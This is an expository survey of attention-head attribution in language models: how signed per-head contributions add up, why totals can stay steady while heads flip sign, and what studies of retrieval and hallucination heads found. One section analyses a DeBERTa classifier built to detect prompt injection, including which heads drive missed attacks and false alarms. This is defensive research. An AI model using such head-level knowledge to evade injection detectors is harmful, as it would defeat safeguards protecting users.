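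readout(x) = e(x) + Σ_h s_h(x) + Σ_l f_l(x)

Here e(x) is the direct contribution of the original token vector (plus any constant terms), s_h(x) is the signed contribution of head h, and f_l(x) is the direct contribution of the feed-forward network in layer l. The same normalisation factor scales every term. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each head's contribution by the position it came from, then adds up the contributions from one span of text across all heads. Researchers can therefore compute a total for a layer, a group of heads or a passage.

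The total over all components is the readout itself, so it is exactly as steady as the model's answers and adds nothing to what the output shows. Only a partial total can be informative about how the model works. A total over the heads alone may be a small part of the readout. In the sign errors that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the contributions of the heads in each layer added up exactly to that layer's attention total, but the best single head had less than 7% of the joint effect of the feed-forward networks. In Gemma-3-27B, the late heads would count as zero in a sum of direct contributions, yet ablating them changed the wrong sign's lead on integrals because they acted through later feed-forward networks.

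### A steady total from unsteady heads

The table gives invented contributions from three heads on two inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +2.0 | −0.6 | +0.70 |
| Head 2 | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.70 |
| Head 3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| Total | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.85 |

Heads 1 and 2 both change sign, but the total changes by only 0.1. A researcher who labelled the heads on input 1 would say that head 1 supports the answer and head 2 opposes it, and both labels would be wrong on input 2. The three heads together add almost 2 to the readout on both inputs.

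Adding down a column combines different heads' contributions on one input. Most rankings of heads instead average along a row, which combines one head's contributions on different inputs. The column total of +1.9 is what the group contributed to the readout on input 1, but head 1's average of +0.70 doesn't describe its contribution on either input.

The total stays nearly the same in this example only because head 2 contributes more when head 1 contributes less. If head 2 had contributed −1.9 on input 2 instead of +1.9, the total would have fallen from +1.9 to −2.0, a larger reversal than in any single head.

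### How correlation limits the gain

Suppose that each of n heads has an average contribution of μ across inputs, with a standard deviation of σ, and that the correlation between any two heads is ρ. The total then has a mean of nμ and a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing the total's standard deviation by its mean gives

relative spread = (σ/μ) √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

The next table shows this calculation for 25 heads with σ/μ = 2, meaning that the standard deviation of each head's contribution is twice its mean. The last column assumes that contributions are normally distributed. These figures are illustrations, not measurements from a model.

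| Correlation ρ | Relative spread of the total | Share of inputs with a negative total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 31% |

A single head would oppose the answer on 31% of inputs. If the heads vary independently, their total almost never opposes it. But a correlation of only 0.2 between heads removes most of this benefit, and adding more heads hardly helps, because the total's spread relative to its mean can't fall below 2√0.2, or about 0.89.

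There seem to be no published estimates of ρ for signed contributions. The nearest evidence comes from *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), which tried to detect hallucinations, here meaning statements that the source passage doesn't support, from how much attention each head gives to that passage. The paper reports high multicollinearity among the heads, meaning that some heads' values can largely be predicted from others'. It also notes that the passage's overall share of attention falls as an answer gets longer, because the model has more tokens to attend to. This could explain part of the multicollinearity. However, attention weights are never negative and don't show what a head writes, so signed contributions could be more or less correlated than attention weights are.

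The design of many recent models adds to the correlation between heads. In all six models that Gema and colleagues tested, groups of heads share keys and values, which they note makes the scores within a group correlated. A total over 25 heads from such a model may therefore be less stable than a total over 25 independent heads.

Copying heads can also reverse together. If they all attend to the same false statement, they will all oppose the true answer, and so will their total. Counterweights make the total steadier, because their contributions should correlate negatively with those of the heads they oppose. One model could therefore have a steady total for one group of heads and a very unsteady total for another.

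The formula also assumes that every head supports the answer on average. If some heads oppose it on average, the averages partly cancel and the relative spread increases, without limit as the mean total approaches zero. Adding up only heads that pass a test like JuICE's rule of consistent sign could avoid this, although there is little need for a total over such heads.

### Weighting heads by their share of the output

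Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) compute a total of this kind for a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, an attack in which a text tries to override a language model's instructions. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a model that reads a whole text at once. For head h in layer k, their Influence Score is

S_kh(x) = Δ_kh(x) · C_kh(x) · α_k(x)

Δ_kh(x) is the head's signed contribution to the readout, which here is the logit for "injection" minus the logit for "benign". C_kh(x) is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α_k(x) is the layer's share of the total output of all the attention layers. The shares add up to one, so the sum over all heads is a weighted average of their contributions. This average is not a part of the readout, unlike the plain sum of the contributions.

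The weights can leave out heads that oppose the rest of their layer. To calculate a head's share, the researchers take the size of the layer's output, subtract the distance between that output and the head's own, and replace negative results with zero. Suppose, in one dimension, that one head writes +4 and another writes −1, so the layer writes +3. The first head gets 3 − 1 = 2, while the second gets 3 − 4 = −1, which becomes zero. Real outputs have hundreds of dimensions, and a head's weight depends on whether it opposes the layer's output as a whole, not on whether it opposes the readout. Some opposing heads could still drop out of the total.

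Bouger and colleagues applied the score to 30,000 prompts, two thirds of them harmless. The strongest head overall, L11H6 in the last layer, pushed in both directions. Among harmless prompts that the classifier labelled correctly, its average score was +0.06 where it pushed towards "injection" and −0.04 where it pushed towards "benign". Among attacks that the classifier missed, the corresponding figures were +0.07 and −0.06. On false alarms, it was the strongest head towards "injection", at +0.13, and was not among the top three towards "benign". The head therefore reverses even among prompts with the same outcome, and because it is so strong, its reversals directly affect the total.

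The total varied with the kind of text. On attacks that the classifier caught, the totals formed a single, fairly narrow peak, but on correctly classified harmless prompts they formed three peaks. When the researchers grouped those harmless prompts by total, the three groups had median lengths of 366, 53 and 19 words. The classifier gave the same correct answer in all three groups, so the total can vary among prompts that get the same answer.

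They then ablated six heads at a time, chosen in three ways. Before ablation, the classifier's F1 score was about 0.91.

| Prompts used to choose the heads | Heads chosen by | Fall in F1 | Change in attacks caught | Change in harmless prompts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | Influence Score | 0.014 | −257 | +50 |
| Attacks caught | Signed contribution alone | 0.009 | −161 | +32 |
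| Attacks caught | Share alone | 0.007 | −117 | +8 |
| Harmless, recognised | Influence Score | 0.009 | −138 | −9 |
| Harmless, recognised | Signed contribution alone | 0.015 | −273 | +47 |
| Harmless, recognised | Share alone | 0.009 | −130 | −8 |

All of these effects are small, and Bouger and colleagues report no comparison with random heads. Weighting helped find heads that matter for catching attacks. For harmless prompts, removing the heads chosen by unweighted contribution lowered F1 the most, but only because the classifier missed more attacks, while recognising 47 more harmless prompts. None of the three methods found heads that the classifier needs to recognise harmless text, since the largest loss was 9 prompts out of more than 20,000. The researchers suggest that the remaining heads compensate for those removed.

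### Subtracting what a head writes from elsewhere

A total can also mix contributions from different parts of the text. Logit-contribution scoring, or LOCOS, the method that Gema and colleagues use to find retrieval heads, keeps the relevant passage separate from everything else. Its score for a head is

score of h = average of [Σ_in φ_hj − (m / (N − m)) Σ_out φ_hj]

φ_hj is the head's contribution from position j to the logit of the correct answer token. The first sum covers the m tokens of the relevant passage, and the second covers the other N − m tokens in the context. The factor in front of the second sum scales it down to a stretch of text as long as the passage. The average is over all the answer tokens in trials that the model gets right.

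Gema and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a 12-token passage in a text of 3,000 tokens. The passage contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the rest of the text contributes 58.3, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens. The score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The plain total is 63.0, and more than 90% of it comes from text unrelated to the question. A head could produce such a total by slightly favouring common words at every position, so the total would be a poor measure of retrieval.

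A head may score negative because it supports the answer mostly from outside the passage, or because it reads the passage and lowers the answer's logit. Gema and colleagues favour the first explanation for the heads with the most negative scores. Disabling the 50 lowest-scoring heads left retrieval close to normal. This is some evidence that the damage from disabling high-scoring heads isn't just the result of removing any heads with a large effect on the answer's logit.

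On Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads cut ROUGE-L, a measure of answer quality, from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the top 50 heads by the best existing method, the retrieval score of Wu and colleagues, reduced it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Ranking heads by attention alone, while still subtracting the rest of the text as LOCOS does, reduced it to 0.148. About half of LOCOS's advantage over the older method therefore comes from this subtraction rather than from measuring what heads write.

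"Disabling" a head here meant replacing its query with an average one. The head still produced an output, but it could no longer use the question to determine where to attend. The same intervention hardly affected arithmetic or the recall of facts learned in training, so the selected heads are fairly specific to retrieval.

LOCOS adds up positions within one head and then averages over trials, but it doesn't add up heads. The ablation therefore shows that the 50 heads matter as a group, but not that their combined contribution is steady from one input to the next. *HydraHead* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a set and its members. Backup heads make the ranks of individual heads noisy even when the selected set is robust. This is evidence that one can select the same group repeatedly, but the group's total contribution could still change sign across inputs.

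### Totals for and against a false answer

Other research adds up supporting and opposing effects separately. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied five models that accept both images and text. They asked questions that presuppose something false about an image, such as the presence of an object that isn't there. Each question had a neutral version about the same image. Their score for a head is

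I_h = average of [L(x) − L(x with the output of h from the neutral question)]

where L(x) is the log-probability of the false answer minus that of the true one. A positive score means that the head normally pushes the model towards the false answer, and Jiang and colleagues call it a driving head. A head with a negative score is a resisting head.

In all five models, the driving effects outweighed the resisting effects, by an average ratio of 1.51 to 1. At that ratio, about 80% of the effects cancel, leaving a net effect of 0.51 out of a total of 2.51. The resisting effects were also concentrated in fewer heads, with the top five accounting for 27.2% of them on average, compared with 14.0% of the driving effects.

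The researchers then set groups of heads to zero while the models answered 500 new questions. Removing driving heads made false answers less common, removing resisting heads made them more common, and removing random heads changed little. Removing equal numbers of driving and resisting heads often brought the rate of false answers back to its normal level or above it. The resisting effects are more concentrated in the top heads, which could explain this result even though the driving total is larger. If the driving effects add up to 1.51 and the resisting effects to 1, the top five driving heads account for about 0.21 and the top five resisting heads for about 0.27, so removing five of each would remove more resistance than drive.

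The driving group's effect kept the same direction on new kinds of question. Jiang and colleagues chose the heads using false claims about objects, but in all five models, removing them also reduced false answers about attributes and relations and on a separate set of misleading questions, by 3 to 32 percentage points. This is good evidence that the group's effect is stable, though the researchers didn't report how many individual heads kept their signs on the new questions.

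The ratio of 1.51 is less informative about stability. Jiang and colleagues averaged each head's score over 256 examples before adding up the heads, so any reversals within a head had already cancelled out. A model whose balance is the same on every image could have the same ratio as one whose balance changes from image to image. Patching scores also include indirect effects, so they don't necessarily add up to the readout as direct contributions do. If one head affects the readout through another, both scores will include some of the same effect.

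In the Pythia models that Wang studied, adding up group effects was reasonably accurate. Removing writers and cancellers together had an effect within 0.09 nats of the sum of their separate effects. Replacing the heads with their averages instead of zeros changed the readout in the same directions, as did repeating the zero ablation on five other random samples of prompts. But a group's effect could change direction on a different task. For example, the six cancellers from one set of number rules supported the right answer on antonyms. Adding up effects across heads does not prevent this if the new task changes what most of the heads do.

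### What a total near zero can hide

A total of zero could come from two heads that contribute +0.1 and −0.1, or from two that contribute +5 and −5. If a change in the prompt weakens the supporting head by a fifth, the total falls by 0.02 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in how easily their answers change. For example, Wang identified writers and cancellers in Pythia-410M whose substantial effects almost cancel.

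A total close to zero can mean either that opposing influences offset each other or that no head has much influence. Bouger and colleagues interpret it as a sign of the former. Reporting the positive and negative contributions separately distinguishes the two cases, and their study does this layer by layer. The two sides largely offset each other through most of the network. In the last layers, the contributions towards "injection" rose abruptly on false alarms, and those towards "benign" rose abruptly on missed attacks. The net total is enough to show that an error arises late, but the separate totals are needed to identify which side changed.

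Totals near zero also cause problems when researchers divide a layer's effect among its heads. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits the probability of each generated token into seven parts. Four come through attention, from the user's question, the retrieved documents, the answer so far and the current token. The other three come from the feed-forward networks, the final normalisation and the initial token vector. Lu and colleagues calculate the parts by recording how much each component changes the token's probability, so the parts add up exactly to the final probability.

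This gives one number for a whole layer of attention. Dividing it in proportion to the heads' logit contributions is unstable when these sum to zero. With contributions of +2.0, −0.5 and +0.4, the heads would get 105%, −26% and 21%, but with +2.0, −1.9 and −0.09, they would get 20,000%, −19,000% and −900%. Lu and colleagues therefore use

share of h = exp(z_h) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_h is the head's contribution to the token's logit. In the milder example, the shares become 78%, 6% and 16%. They are stable and always add up to one, but the head that opposed the token now gets credit for a small part of its probability. The method keeps the layer's total exact and gives up the signs of the individual heads.

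### Pooled and head-by-head detectors

If totals across heads kept all the useful information, a detector that pools heads should recognise errors about as well as one that keeps them separate. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, tested this on six models that answer questions about images or describe them, where a hallucination is a statement that the image doesn't support. For every head and token, they measured how the head divided its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own answer. They trained linear classifiers to recognise hallucinated tokens, with and without averaging the heads in each layer.

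The table gives each classifier's AUROC as a percentage, averaged over the six models.

| Test | Heads averaged within each layer | Heads kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| POPE (yes-or-no questions about objects) | 90.1 | 96.5 |
| AMBER (yes-or-no questions, including attributes and relations) | 89.5 | 97.4 |
| M-HalDetect (image descriptions) | 76.9 | 84.3 |
| COCO-Caption (image descriptions) | 83.9 | 94.2 |

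Keeping the heads separate improved the result in all 24 combinations of model and test. The final detector, which also describes each head's attention relative to its usual pattern, reached a mean AUROC of 93.23.

A classifier with separate heads takes many more numbers as input, 4,096 instead of 128 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it might have done better for that reason alone. Another experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers shuffled the heads differently for each token, which kept the number of inputs the same but removed the information about which head each came from. On two models and two tasks, the classifier's AUROC fell from 90–99 to 74–91. It therefore matters which heads change, as well as how much they change overall.

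The head-by-head detector also adds up heads, since it is a linear classifier that multiplies each input by a learned weight and sums the results. If one head gives the image 0.2 less attention during a hallucination and another gives it 0.2 more, their average doesn't change, but with weights of −1 and +1 their weighted sum rises by 0.4. The experiment is therefore evidence against giving every head the same weight, not against adding heads up. Equal weights are right for reconstructing the readout, because signed contributions are already in the same unit, but they may not be right for predicting whether the readout is wrong.

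Wang and colleagues also report that heads have very stable roles on tokens that the image supports. They split those tokens at random into two halves, calculated each head's average division of attention in each half, and found a correlation of at least 0.9999 between the two sets of averages. This correlation doesn't show that a head behaves the same way on every input. Suppose a head gives the image 80% of its attention on half of the tokens and none on the rest. Its average will be close to 40% in any large random sample, so the two averages will agree almost perfectly even though the head never gives the image 40% on any token. The heads' behaviour also depended on the task, as the link between image attention and hallucination changed direction between the yes-or-no questions and the image descriptions.

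Pooling can still work when the heads have something in common. Jiang and colleagues selected resisting heads whose effects had the same sign, averaged their output vectors, and trained a classifier on the average to recognise questions with false premises. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 on the five models. Averaging vectors also keeps the direction of the heads' output, whereas the pooled version in *Role-Break* reduced each whole layer to four attention shares. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that selecting the heads explains the better result, but that explanation would fit the correlation formula, which assumes that the heads share a positive average.

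### The closest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to compare how often the contributions of individual heads in a fixed group change sign with how often their total does. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) comes closest. It compares one selected head with the average of all heads, to test whether the average gives a more reliable and stable estimate of a model's uncertainty.

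Their method follows a model's confidence through its answer:

c_t = α p_t + (1 − α) a_t c_(t−1)

Here p_t is the probability of token t, c_t is the confidence after that token, a_t is an attention weight, and α sets the balance between the two terms. In the original method, a_t comes from the head in each layer that attends most to the previous token on average. Hajji and colleagues replaced that weight with the average over all heads in the layer and measured how well the resulting scores identified hallucinations in eight question-answering datasets combined.

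| Model | One selected head per layer | Average of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| Falcon-10B | 0.796 | 0.803 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.791 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.768 | 0.762 |

The average did slightly better than the selected heads on five models and slightly worse on Gemma-2-9B, with differences in AUROC of less than 0.01. On passages that contradict themselves, the selected heads did better in Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 0.709 compared with 0.696 for the average. Even a clear advantage would have been only indirect evidence about signed totals, because attention weights can't cancel as supporting and opposing contributions do, and a detector's accuracy over a whole dataset doesn't measure how much its inputs vary from one prompt to another.
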